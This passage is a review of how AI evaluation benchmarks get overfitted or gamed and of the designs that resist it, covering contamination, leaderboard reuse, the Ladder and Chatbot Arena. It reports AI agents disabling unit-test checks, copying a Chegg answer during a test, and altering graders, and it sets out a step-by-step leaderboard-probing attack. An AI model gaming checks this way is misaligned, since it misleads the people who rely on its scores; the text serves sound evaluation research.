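# Which properties make evaluation benchmarks resistant to overfitting and gaming

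## What does it mean to overfit or game a benchmark?

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules for comparing systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a benchmark's task, test dataset and metric. The task specifies the problem, usually as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The test dataset pairs each input with the correct output, and the metric turns the model's successes and failures into a number. In MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, the task is to name the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, and the metric is accuracy, the share of test images whose digit the model names correctly.

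Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in classifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report a result as if it were the ability itself, so a model that scores high on mathematics problems is taken to be able to reason mathematically. But a score can rise without any improvement in the ability. People speak of overfitting when a system, or its developers' choices, have adapted too closely to one particular test, and of gaming when someone pursues the score by means other than improving the ability. The two can be hard to distinguish because carelessness and deliberate effort can produce the same inflated score.

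### Why developers split their data

A machine learning system usually does better on the examples it learned from than on new ones, and its performance on new ones is what matters. If users only ever gave it inputs from its training data, a lookup table would do the same job, as the University of Cambridge teaching note *Dataset splitting* points out.

Developers therefore divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training set. They use the validation set to choose settings and compare versions, and may score against it as often as they like during development. The held-out test set is kept from them and used only for scoring, ideally just once, according to the Cambridge note.

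A score on the held-out test set is an estimate. For a model f and n test items with inputs xᵢ and correct outputs yᵢ, it is the average error

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the penalty that the metric attaches to a wrong output. The quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over all the cases that the same source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions for reading the one as the other. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The items must be independent draws from a single, unchanging distribution. And there must be enough of them for the average to settle down.

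Most ways of inflating a score violate the independence condition because they let information about the test answers influence the model or the choice of model. This can happen in several ways, and preventing one may not prevent the others.

### Five ways a score can mislead

Adaptive overfitting occurs when scores exceed true performance because earlier scores on the same test guided later choices. In an example from the Cambridge note, a researcher has 1,000 items to sort into two classes and sets aside 100 for testing. An existing method, A, gets 68% of them right, and the researcher's own method, B, gets 64%. The researcher changes a setting and gets 62%, keeps trying, and after eight experiments reaches 77% and reports it. If both methods reliably classify 40% of all items and guess at random on the rest, both have a true accuracy of 70%. In that case, the new settings only changed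 which of B's guesses happened to be right, without improving the method.

In this example, information about the test set reached the model through the researcher, who kept what scored well. This happened even though nobody cheated and the model never saw a test answer. A 1973 pattern recognition textbook, quoted in the textbook chapter *Datasets*, called this "training on the testing data". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same process in language models, where developers repeatedly evaluate on a familiar benchmark and tune based on the results. The size of the error depends on the number of tries and the size of the test set.

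Contamination, which is more direct, means that test questions or answers are present in the model's training data. Language models learn from scrapes of the web, and if a scrape includes an exam question and its solution, the model may recall the solution instead of working it out. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems compares such a model to a student who has crammed for the exam and may outrank a better student who has not. Developers can contaminate a model without knowing it. A filter that searches for matching strings will miss a paraphrased test item, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes, and test material can also enter through other datasets derived from the benchmark.

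A model with clean training data can still use answer retrieval, which means finding the known answer during the test, for example on the web or in the history of a code repository. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with a medical exam question. Partway through its reasoning, the agent, a language model with access to web search, opened a page on the study-help site Chegg that contained the answer. It then dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer. Wang and colleagues call this contamination, but cleaning the training data would not have prevented it, while cutting off web access would have.

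Reward hacking is earning a score without doing the intended task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward and sometimes finds a way to collect it that its designers did not foresee. The term also applies to benchmarks. Many coding benchmarks report a unit-test pass rate, the share of tasks in which the submitted program passes a set of automatic tests. Instead of repairing the program, an agent can disable the lines that check whether it works. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, lists this trick among the examples they found in logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models.

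Whether the agent knew that it was breaking a rule does not matter for measurement. The longer write-up from NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, uses the evaluator's intent as the criterion, because a solution the evaluator did not intend may mean that the test is measuring something else. Sources group these behaviors differently. Hamin and Edelman separate "grader gaming" from "solution contamination", their name for finding the answer. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts attempts to recover hidden answers or alter the grading machinery as exploits. The narrower terms are more useful to a designer, since a sealed network keeps an agent away from published answers but does not stop it from editing a test.

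The last way to inflate a score is to make many attempts and report only the best, which works even if the model has had no contact with the answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies could enter several private variants of a model and publish only the one that scored highest. Even if every variant is scored fairly, the published score is too high on average, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. Adaptive overfitting exploits the same noise, but there the developer uses each result to guide the next attempt, whereas selective reporting works even if all the variants are fixed in advance.

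### When an honest score measures the wrong thing

A benchmark that blocks all five routes may still produce misleading scores if its construct validity is low. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that the benchmark's designers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Scores on the word problems support claims about mathematical reasoning only to the extent that the problems represent it.

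Their example of a weak link is a benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates sit without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could solve every problem by legitimate reasoning and still make mistakes on the same kind of problem with larger numbers. Its score would accurately reflect its performance on the exam but would be a poor guide to its mathematical ability in general.

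Freiesleben and Zezulka write the inference from a benchmark result as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the conclusion somebody wants to draw, and A stands for further assumptions, such as that the images in a test set represent image classification in general. M(F) alone does not imply I. Keeping the test secret supports M(F) but does not support A. For example, a secret test of long division with new numbers every time would be very hard to overfit, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether a system can build a good predictive model.

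Reward hacking is similar to poor construct validity because both depend on a gap between the task as intended and the task as built. A reward-hacking system exploits that gap, whereas poor construct validity misleads people even when every system does exactly what the designer asked.

### Goodhart's law

Writers on benchmarks often treat overfitting and gaming as cases of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to training on test items, selective reporting and tuning to the taste of human raters. On this account, each practice weakens the correlation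 between score and ability, and the score comes to reflect the effort spent on raising it.

Goodhart's law describes the symptom fairly but is too loose to guide benchmark design. It gives no rate, so an organiser cannot use it to predict whether a test will survive ten submissions or ten thousand. It also doesn't identify how scores become inflated, which an organiser needs to know to choose between cutting off web access, limiting submissions and rewriting the grader. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the law had no formal statement until recent years.

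In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds of failure. They say ambiguous terminology hides the differences between them. In the regressional kind, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for high values also selects for lucky noise. They consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. Reporting the best of many attempts is a clear case. In the extremal kind, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, an intervention breaks the relation, as when a teacher alters the grades. The adversarial kind involves another agent with its own goals.

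This is an improvement, but it still classifies failures by how the measure diverges from the goal, while a benchmark designer needs to know where to add safeguards. Contamination and answer retrieval both raise the measure without advancing the goal, so the scheme gives little reason to distinguish them. The difference matters to the designer because contamination depends on what the model was trained on, and answer retrieval depends on what it can access during the test.

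### What a designer can choose

A benchmark's designer controls seven things that affect overfitting and gaming. One is who sees the questions. Organisers can publish them, keep them private, or write new ones for each test. A question that has never been shared outside the organisation cannot be in anybody's training data. Who sees the answers is a separate decision, because organisers can publish every question and still keep the answers private.

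A third choice is when the answers come into existence, which divides benchmarks into two broad types. In a static benchmark, the tasks and their correct answers exist before anyone tests the system, and they do not change. MNIST is static, and so is a secret exam, because its answer key already exists. A live tournament is a recurring contest in which entrants submit predictions before the answers exist. The hedge fund Numerai runs one on stock returns, releasing new data from Tuesday to Saturday and asking entrants to predict a target 60 business days ahead. The correct answer is then a delayed label, meaning that it becomes known only some time after the entrant submits a prediction. In Numerai's published data files, the most recent targets stay blank until the returns are known.

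A benchmark's subject matter does not determine its type. A backtest on stock prices is as static as MNIST, because it tests a prediction method on past data whose outcomes are already known. Chatbot Arena fits neither type well. Its questions are new every day, but users vote for the responses they prefer, and there is no correct answer to wait for.

Designers also decide whether entrants can recognise the inputs. They can obfuscate features by removing the variables' names, units and real-world identity. Numerai does this, so entrants cannot match a prediction to a particular stock or trade on it elsewhere.

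In non-stationary data, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes over time, as it may in markets. This breaks the condition that all test items come from one unchanging distribution, so a good score in one period may not carry over to the next.

The more feedback entrants get, the more they can learn from the test itself. Kenneth Church, quoted in *Datasets*, recalled that speech researchers in a US defence programme of the 1980s first objected to two tests a year but later began to evaluate themselves every hour. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that began in 2006, split its secret ratings in half, using one half for a running leaderboard and the other to decide the winner. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) places an algorithm between the analyst and the test data to limit how much each answer reveals. Feedback is also limited when labels arrive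 late, as at Numerai, where a round takes about three months.

Finally, designers can influence the reward for a good score and the penalty for a bad one. A good score on a leaderboard improves an entrant's reputation, and entry is usually free. Entrants at Numerai may stake the company's cryptocurrency on their predictions; a positive score earns more of it, and a negative score destroys part of the stake. Someone who stakes on twenty variants in the hope that one scores well therefore loses part of the stake on each variant that scores below zero.

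These choices can be made separately in principle, but existing benchmarks combine them. According to its *How It Works*, NumeraiAgentBench tests AI coding agents on building models for the Numerai contest, so it has obfuscated features, delayed labels and market data. If its scores proved hard to inflate, we couldn't tell from that alone which of these properties was responsible.

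## How often can a hidden test set be reused before its scores mislead?

Every score an organiser returns reveals a little about the test's secret answers. How misleading scores become with repeated testing depends mainly on whether the developer uses earlier scores to decide what to submit next.

### Models chosen before and after seeing scores

Suppose first that a developer writes down k models before seeing any score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for this case. If the test set has n independent items and the penalty on each lies between 0 and 1, the probability that any of the k measured errors differs from the true error by more than ε is at most

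2k · exp(−2ε²n).

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average over n independent items is far from its true value, and the factor k extends that bound to all k models. Because k is outside the exponential and n is inside it, testing many more models widens the margin of error only slightly. With 10,000 items, there is at least a 95% chance that 100 scores are all within 2.0 percentage points of their true values. For a million models, the margin is 3.0 points.

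This calculation requires every model to be independent of the test items. Once a developer uses the last score to choose the next model, that model depends on the test set and the bound no longer applies to it.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how bad the adaptive case can get. The test consists of n yes/no questions, and the leaderboard returns the share that each submission answers correctly. In a slightly more efficient version of their attack, the attacker does the following:

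1. Fill in k answer sheets by tossing a coin for every question.
2. Submit them all and note the scores.
3. Reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, so that a sheet with 49.3% becomes a sheet with 50.7%.
4. Take a majority vote of the k sheets on each question, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt's attacker throws the low-scoring sheets away instead of reversing them, which wastes about half of the submissions.

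A coin-tossed sheet scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or half a point when n is 10,000. After step 3 all the deviations point upwards, and the average sheet has an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/√(2πn), here about 50.4%. An edge of 0.4 points is useless on a single sheet. But as the attacker adds sheets, the expected surplus of correct votes on a question grows in proportion to k, while the random scatter of the vote grows only in proportion to √k. The majority vote therefore has an expected accuracy of about

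1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n),

as long as k is small compared with n. With 10,000 questions, that is 53% after 100 submissions and 60% after 1,000. The attacker has not read a single question, and on new questions the method would still score 50%.

The table below compares the two cases for a test of 10,000 questions. The margins in the middle column hold with 95% probability. The last entry uses the full normal approximation because the short formula overstates the gain when k is as large as n.

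| Submissions | Margin of error, all models fixed in advance | Inflation from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 29 points |

Only the final submission in this attack, which combines the coin-tossed sheets, is adaptive. The scores of the individual sheets obey the bound for fixed models and are unbiased estimates of their true accuracy, 50%. A single adaptive submission is enough to produce a score that doesn't reflect ability.

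*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, a 2016 paper on contest design, mentions two reasons a contestant might probe a leaderboard. The contestant might want to inflate a public score to discourage rivals from making a final submission, or to reconstruct the hidden labels and train on them.

### The Ladder

The attack succeeds because the leaderboard returns an informative score for every submission, however poor. Blum and Hardt's remedy, an algorithm called the Ladder, compares each new submission with the contestant's best result so far. If the new error is lower by more than a margin η, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. A contestant whose accuracy rises from 50.6% to 50.7% learns only that the new submission did not beat the old one by more than the margin.

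The guarantee rests on a counting argument. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so with η = 0.01 the displayed figure can improve only about a hundred times, however many submissions arrive. The full history of replies then fits into roughly (1/η + 2) · log(4k/η) bits, which limits the number of different paths that any strategy could follow. Blum and Hardt can therefore apply the bound for fixed models to every model on every possible path. With a well-chosen η, the displayed best error is, with high probability, within a constant multiple of

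(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

of the true best error. The number of submissions enters only through a logarithm, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard the attacker's gain grows with √k.

The Ladder guarantees accuracy only for the best score so far, not for every submission. This lets it avoid a limit implied by two results that Blum and Hardt cite, one by Hardt and Ullman and the other by Steinke and Ullman. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models.

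The guarantee is also loose. For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's inequality allows an error of about 16 points at 95% confidence, which is more than the attack gains on an unprotected leaderboard. The guarantee becomes useful when there are very many submissions. With a million, the allowed error rises only to about 19 points, while an attacker on an ordinary leaderboard would have recovered nearly every answer.

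The Ladder did much better in simulation than its worst case. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to it by keeping only the sheets that had improved the displayed score, and the resulting bias was no larger than one would expect from the luckiest of k random sheets. The Ladder also changed little for honest contestants. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform where companies and researchers post prediction problems for anyone to enter. They used a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically by checking whether an improvement exceeds its standard error. A few neighbouring entries in the top ten changed places, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

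It has two known weak points. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that it is vulnerable to severe overfitting when the test set is small. A contestant may also open several accounts and pool what each one learns. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error within ε then takes on the order of M/ε³ test items, ignoring logarithmic factors, where M is the number of accounts. Ten accounts would need about ten times as much data as one.

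### The reusable holdout

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) consider an analyst who can use the training data freely but can access the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's error rate, and Thresholdout computes its average on the training set and the held-out set. If the two averages are close, the analyst receives only a confirmation, which amounts to a single bit of information. If they are far apart, the model has overfitted to the training data, and the analyst receives an estimate with random noise added.

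The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one member. Here the members are the test items, and when no single item has much influence on the replies, the analyst cannot tailor a model to particular items. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions Thresholdout can answer is exponential in n, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits is at most quadratic in n. Only questions that detect overfitting count toward the quadratic limit.

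A company could run this inside its own development process, where it controls access to the data. It fits public contests less well. Kaggle contestants receive the test inputs and send back a list of labels, so the organiser can't know what they trained on or how they produced the labels. The Ladder suits these contests better because it requires only the submitted labels from contestants.

### Rounding, submission limits and a private final set

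Most organisers use simpler safeguards, such as rounding the scores. At the time of Blum and Hardt's paper, Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which offers no real protection because the attack's effect still grows as √(k/n) unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n. For 10,000 items, that threshold is one percentage point, and a leaderboard rounded that coarsely could not separate most of the leading entries in a close contest.

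Limiting submissions helps more, but the attacker's gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, k, so an organiser has to cut the allowance to a quarter to halve the inflation. A limit also works only if the organiser can tell who is submitting, since one person could get around it with several accounts.

The most effective simple measure is to decide the winner on a second hidden test set, as the Netflix Prize did. Kaggle mixes the public and private test items and releases them all without labels. Contestants submit predictions for every item but see only their score on the public ones until the contest ends. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, where the leaderboard score used 4,000 of 12,000 labels, the attacker's final predictions were still no better than chance on the other 8,000.

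The private test set protects the final ranking but not the public leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, which drew close to 2,000 participants. Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but came eighth on the private one. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its score. A later analysis that resampled the test data found that the first-placed entry on the private set had a solid lead.

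Returning even a bare score after each submission weakens the protection of a private test set, because developers can use the scores to infer what the set contains. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about "golden samples", an industrial term it borrows for test data that an independent party holds and never discloses. The same problem arises when systems are scored repeatedly on the private tasks of ARC, a puzzle benchmark, and when a fund backtests one trading rule after another on the same price history.

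### What happened on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By this theory, the most popular benchmarks of the 2010s should have produced seriously misleading scores. ImageNet tests whether a model can name the object in a photograph, and CIFAR-10 does the same with tiny images in ten classes. Researchers tuned models on both for almost a decade. The test data was not even hidden, since for most ImageNet papers, researchers developed and tested their models on the benchmark's public validation set.

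Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether reuse had inflated scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by building a new test set for each. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, the Tiny Images collection and Flickr respectively, and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. They then scored a wide range of published models on the new images.

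Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. Taken alone, this looks like the result of years of tuning to the test. Recht and colleagues, however, split the change in a model's error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

Here S and S′ are the old and new test sets, D and D′ are the sources they come from, and L is the model's error on each. The first bracket is adaptive overfitting. The second is the effect of any systematic difference in difficulty between the old and new images. The third is sampling error in the new set, which is about one point for 10,000 images, far too small to explain the drop.

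To separate the first two, they looked at how the drop varied between models. Later models lost the least, although adaptive overfitting should have hurt them most because they came out of a longer history of tuning on the same images. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older VGG model fell from 93.0% to 84.9%. Across all models, an extra point on the old test was associated with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The order of the models hardly changed.

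Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder than the originals. When they restricted the new ImageNet set to the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. Their argument is persuasive about how models rank but less complete about how accurate they are, because inflation that affected all models equally would not show up in the slope relating new scores to old ones, and a test set built from scratch can never match the old source perfectly.

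### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle's private sets avoid that difficulty because in most contests the public and private items come from one random split. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the two scores generally rose together and stayed nearly equal. One of these contests received more than 35,000 submissions.

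They then looked at the top 10% of public scores, where tuning to the leaderboard should be most visible. In two of the four largest accuracy contests, the public and private scores still matched closely. In the other two, they differed by about one point, with the public score too high in one contest and too low in the other. A stricter statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the leading entries, but with hundreds of thousands of test items, even a tiny systematic gap is detectable.

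Five accuracy contests had much larger gaps, and all five had a visible defect. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. Another had about 4,000 test items but took them from only seven human subjects, so the items were far from independent. The other three had a public or private set of only 90 to 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, but note that a reliable recommendation would need a broader study. More recently, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variance.

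Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reuse make machine learning more reliable. Their data cannot settle that, because Kaggle already limited how often contestants could submit and awarded prizes on the private score, so a contestant who overfitted the public set risked losing. The contests show that a large test set remains largely reliable with those safeguards in place, but not how reliable it would be if the public score decided the prize.

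### Why the damage was small

Blum and Hardt suggest one reason in their conclusion. Many researchers use the test score only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and drop the model if it does not, so they are unintentionally running the Ladder. The random-submission attack instead extracts information by combining thousands of tiny score differences, which no ordinary researcher would bother to do.

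Another reason is that the models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that image classifiers make highly similar predictions and shows, in theory and in experiment, that this allows a test set to be reused more times before its scores mislead. If two models give the same answer on 85% of the images, only the other 15% can produce a difference in score. Testing a thousand such models therefore gives far fewer chances for a lucky score than testing a thousand independent ones. Two models that agree on 85% of the images can still differ in accuracy by as much as 15 points, which leaves room for real progress.

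Rising accuracy also helps, because it leaves less noise to exploit. On 10,000 items, the standard error of a score is 0.5 points for a model that is right half the time and about 0.2 points for one that is right 95% of the time.

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Ladder, the reusable holdout and the Kaggle study, argues in the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that model rankings replicate to a surprising degree but scores do not, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. In support, Hardt cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its makers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

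If that is right, a heavily reused test set can still show which of two models is better, but it is a poor basis for claims about absolute accuracy, such as that a model has surpassed humans. Hardt also warns that rankings may not be as stable for language models. Evaluators do not know what those models were trained on, and many benchmarks now merge dozens of tasks into one ranking, where adding a weak model can change the order at the top.

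### A contest with eleven scenarios

A recent contest for AI agents shows how much this resilience depends on the size of the test set. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in which agents handled maintenance questions about industrial equipment, such as which faults in a cooling unit its temperature sensors could detect. In the planning track, contestants improved the instructions that a fixed language model followed to draw up a plan. In the execution track, they improved the code that carried out a plan. Teams received scores on 11 development scenarios, whose wording they never saw, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 new scenarios.

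Public and hidden results agreed moderately for planning but not for execution. Patel and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.69 across the 20 teams with a planning entry, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. An appendix gives 0.62 with a p-value of 0.04 but does not state the number of teams. That p-value fits the 11 teams that the organisers ranked in both tracks, and would be far smaller with 20. For execution, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams. The team that led the public ranking fell from 72.7% to 45.5% on the hidden test, while two others rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

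The data are too thin to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. With 13 teams, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.13 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.45, which leaves room for a moderate positive relationship. Each of the 11 scenarios is worth about nine points. If a team's true success rate were 54%, its score would vary from one set of 11 scenarios to another with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so chance alone could reorder most of the teams.

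The execution results also do not look like adaptive overfitting, which should lower hidden scores. The average fell by only 1.4 points, from 54.6 to 53.2. The planning average fell by 11.3 points, which could reflect tuning to the development scenarios or harder new ones. Most teams reached their best score within about five completed submissions, so heavy reuse is an unlikely explanation for either track. Whatever the cause, 11 hidden items are too few for an organiser to produce a reliable ranking, though they can reveal that the public one is unreliable.

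### Reporting the best of many

Publishing only the best of many variants also inflates scores more when the test set is small. Suppose a company tests 20 variants of a model on 500 items, and each variant has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the company will announce a score of roughly 83%, about 3.3 points too high.

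That figure assumes that the variants make independent errors. Variants of one model usually fail on many of the same items, which shrinks the gain. If their item-by-item errors have a correlation of 0.75, the gain halves to about 1.7 points. Using 5,000 items instead of 500 would cut the original gain to about one point. A test on fresh items removes the gain entirely if the company chooses its variant first and publishes the new score regardless of the result.

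The voting site Chatbot Arena became the main public example. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. To measure the benefit of entering several variants, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

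They also simulated the practice, but the size of the simulated effect is unclear. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

LMArena, the leaderboard's organiser, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objects that the researchers arbitrarily chose the spread between variants that the simulated gain depends on. LMArena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It adds that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could enter as many variants as the site had capacity for.

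The organisers have a point about the identical copies, since a 17-point difference is within the noise when each rating is uncertain by about 20 points either way. But selective reporting turns that noise into an upward bias. Intervals that wide imply a standard error of about 10 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 20 points too high. More votes per variant would reduce the bias, which helps explain why the organisers' figure is lower. Both calculations can be correct, because they assume different amounts of data and different spreads between variants.

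Fresh votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from real differences between the variants. If one of the 27 appeals more to Arena voters, its high rating will last. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site has helped a provider find its best model. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a provider with a single entry can't choose among variants this way, and that the model that wins votes on the site may not be better elsewhere. They found that adding Arena data to a model's training mix raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts related to the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena answers that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as its judge, so the result is weak evidence about ratings from human voters.

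The software developer Simon Willison criticised the organisers' first reply for not addressing cherry-picking. The organisers had stressed that the site publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. Willison noted that a provider could still enter dozens of variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the other results unpublished.

LMArena's policy of May 2025 still allows providers to test several variants privately (LMArena, 2025). If a provider tested more than 10 in parallel, the site marks the released model's score as provisional until the model has collected 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further by permanently publishing every result, including those of private variants, and strictly limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Under the current rule, a provider can test ten variants without having its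 score marked provisional, although the highest score among ten equally good variants is, on average, 1.5 standard errors above their true level.

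## Do secret or newly written questions stop models from learning the test?

Limiting submissions restricts what developers can learn from their scores, but it doesn't prevent a model from being trained on the test questions. Organisers try to prevent that by keeping their questions secret or writing new ones. Both measures work well against memorised answers, but less well if the model was trained on very similar questions or if the answer to a new question was already public.

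### How test questions reach training data

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, lists three sources of contamination: web pages that quote benchmark questions, synthetic training data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test portion. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that after a developer deletes a question, fragments of solutions and records of discussions may remain in the data and may lead a model to the answer.

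Filtering training data for quality can increase a model's exposure to leaked test questions. Many developers score web pages with a quality classifier and train only on the best few percent. *Gaperon* (2025) planted 35 benchmark documents in a large web corpus and compared how four classifiers ranked them. The classifiers that were better at picking useful training text also tended to rank the benchmark documents higher. With one of them, DCLM, keeping only the top 5% of pages would make a leaked question about 20 times as likely to appear in a training batch, because the filter would keep the question and remove 95% of the other text.

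### Why filters and canary strings miss copies

Developers usually look for test questions in training data by matching text. The K2-Horizon team splits each question into overlapping runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and searches every training document for a match. By this measure, at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data are contaminated. But *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that the search can miss paraphrases and translations, as text matching usually does.

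A canary string is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's makers put in every file they publish. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This relies on developers' cooperation, and it fails if somebody copies a question to a forum without the string or writes a new question that closely resembles one in the benchmark.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much text matching misses. They searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. For each test question, they retrieved the training texts closest in meaning and had a language model judge whether learning to solve each one would be enough to solve the test question. They found at least one such "semantic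 duplicate" for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

They then ran these duplicates through the filters that developers had described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, and through some standard alternatives. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters combined removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

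The MBPP figure is less alarming than it looks. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain a function that does this. A model that learned to flatten lists from such code has learned some programming, which is what MBPP is supposed to test. The CodeForces figure is more worrying because contest problems are meant to require a new idea.

Exact copies of test questions also end up in training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, word for word in data that the Olmo team used for reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the copies only because the data was public, so it would be unfair to assume that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than models with secret training data.

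Some developers now use a language model as a judge in their own filters. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter that checked post-training data against 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 samples. These were only 0.09% of the data, but they matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions and affected 22 of the 30 benchmarks. A low share of contaminated documents, such as K2-Horizon's, can therefore accompany a much higher share of contaminated questions.

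### What practice on similar questions does to a score

Spiesberger and colleagues also split MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, into two halves of 125 questions and trained Olmo 3 on copies of one half. Its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the half it was trained on and to 87.3% on the other half. Training on reworded copies had nearly the same effect, but training on texts that were only similar in topic did not help.

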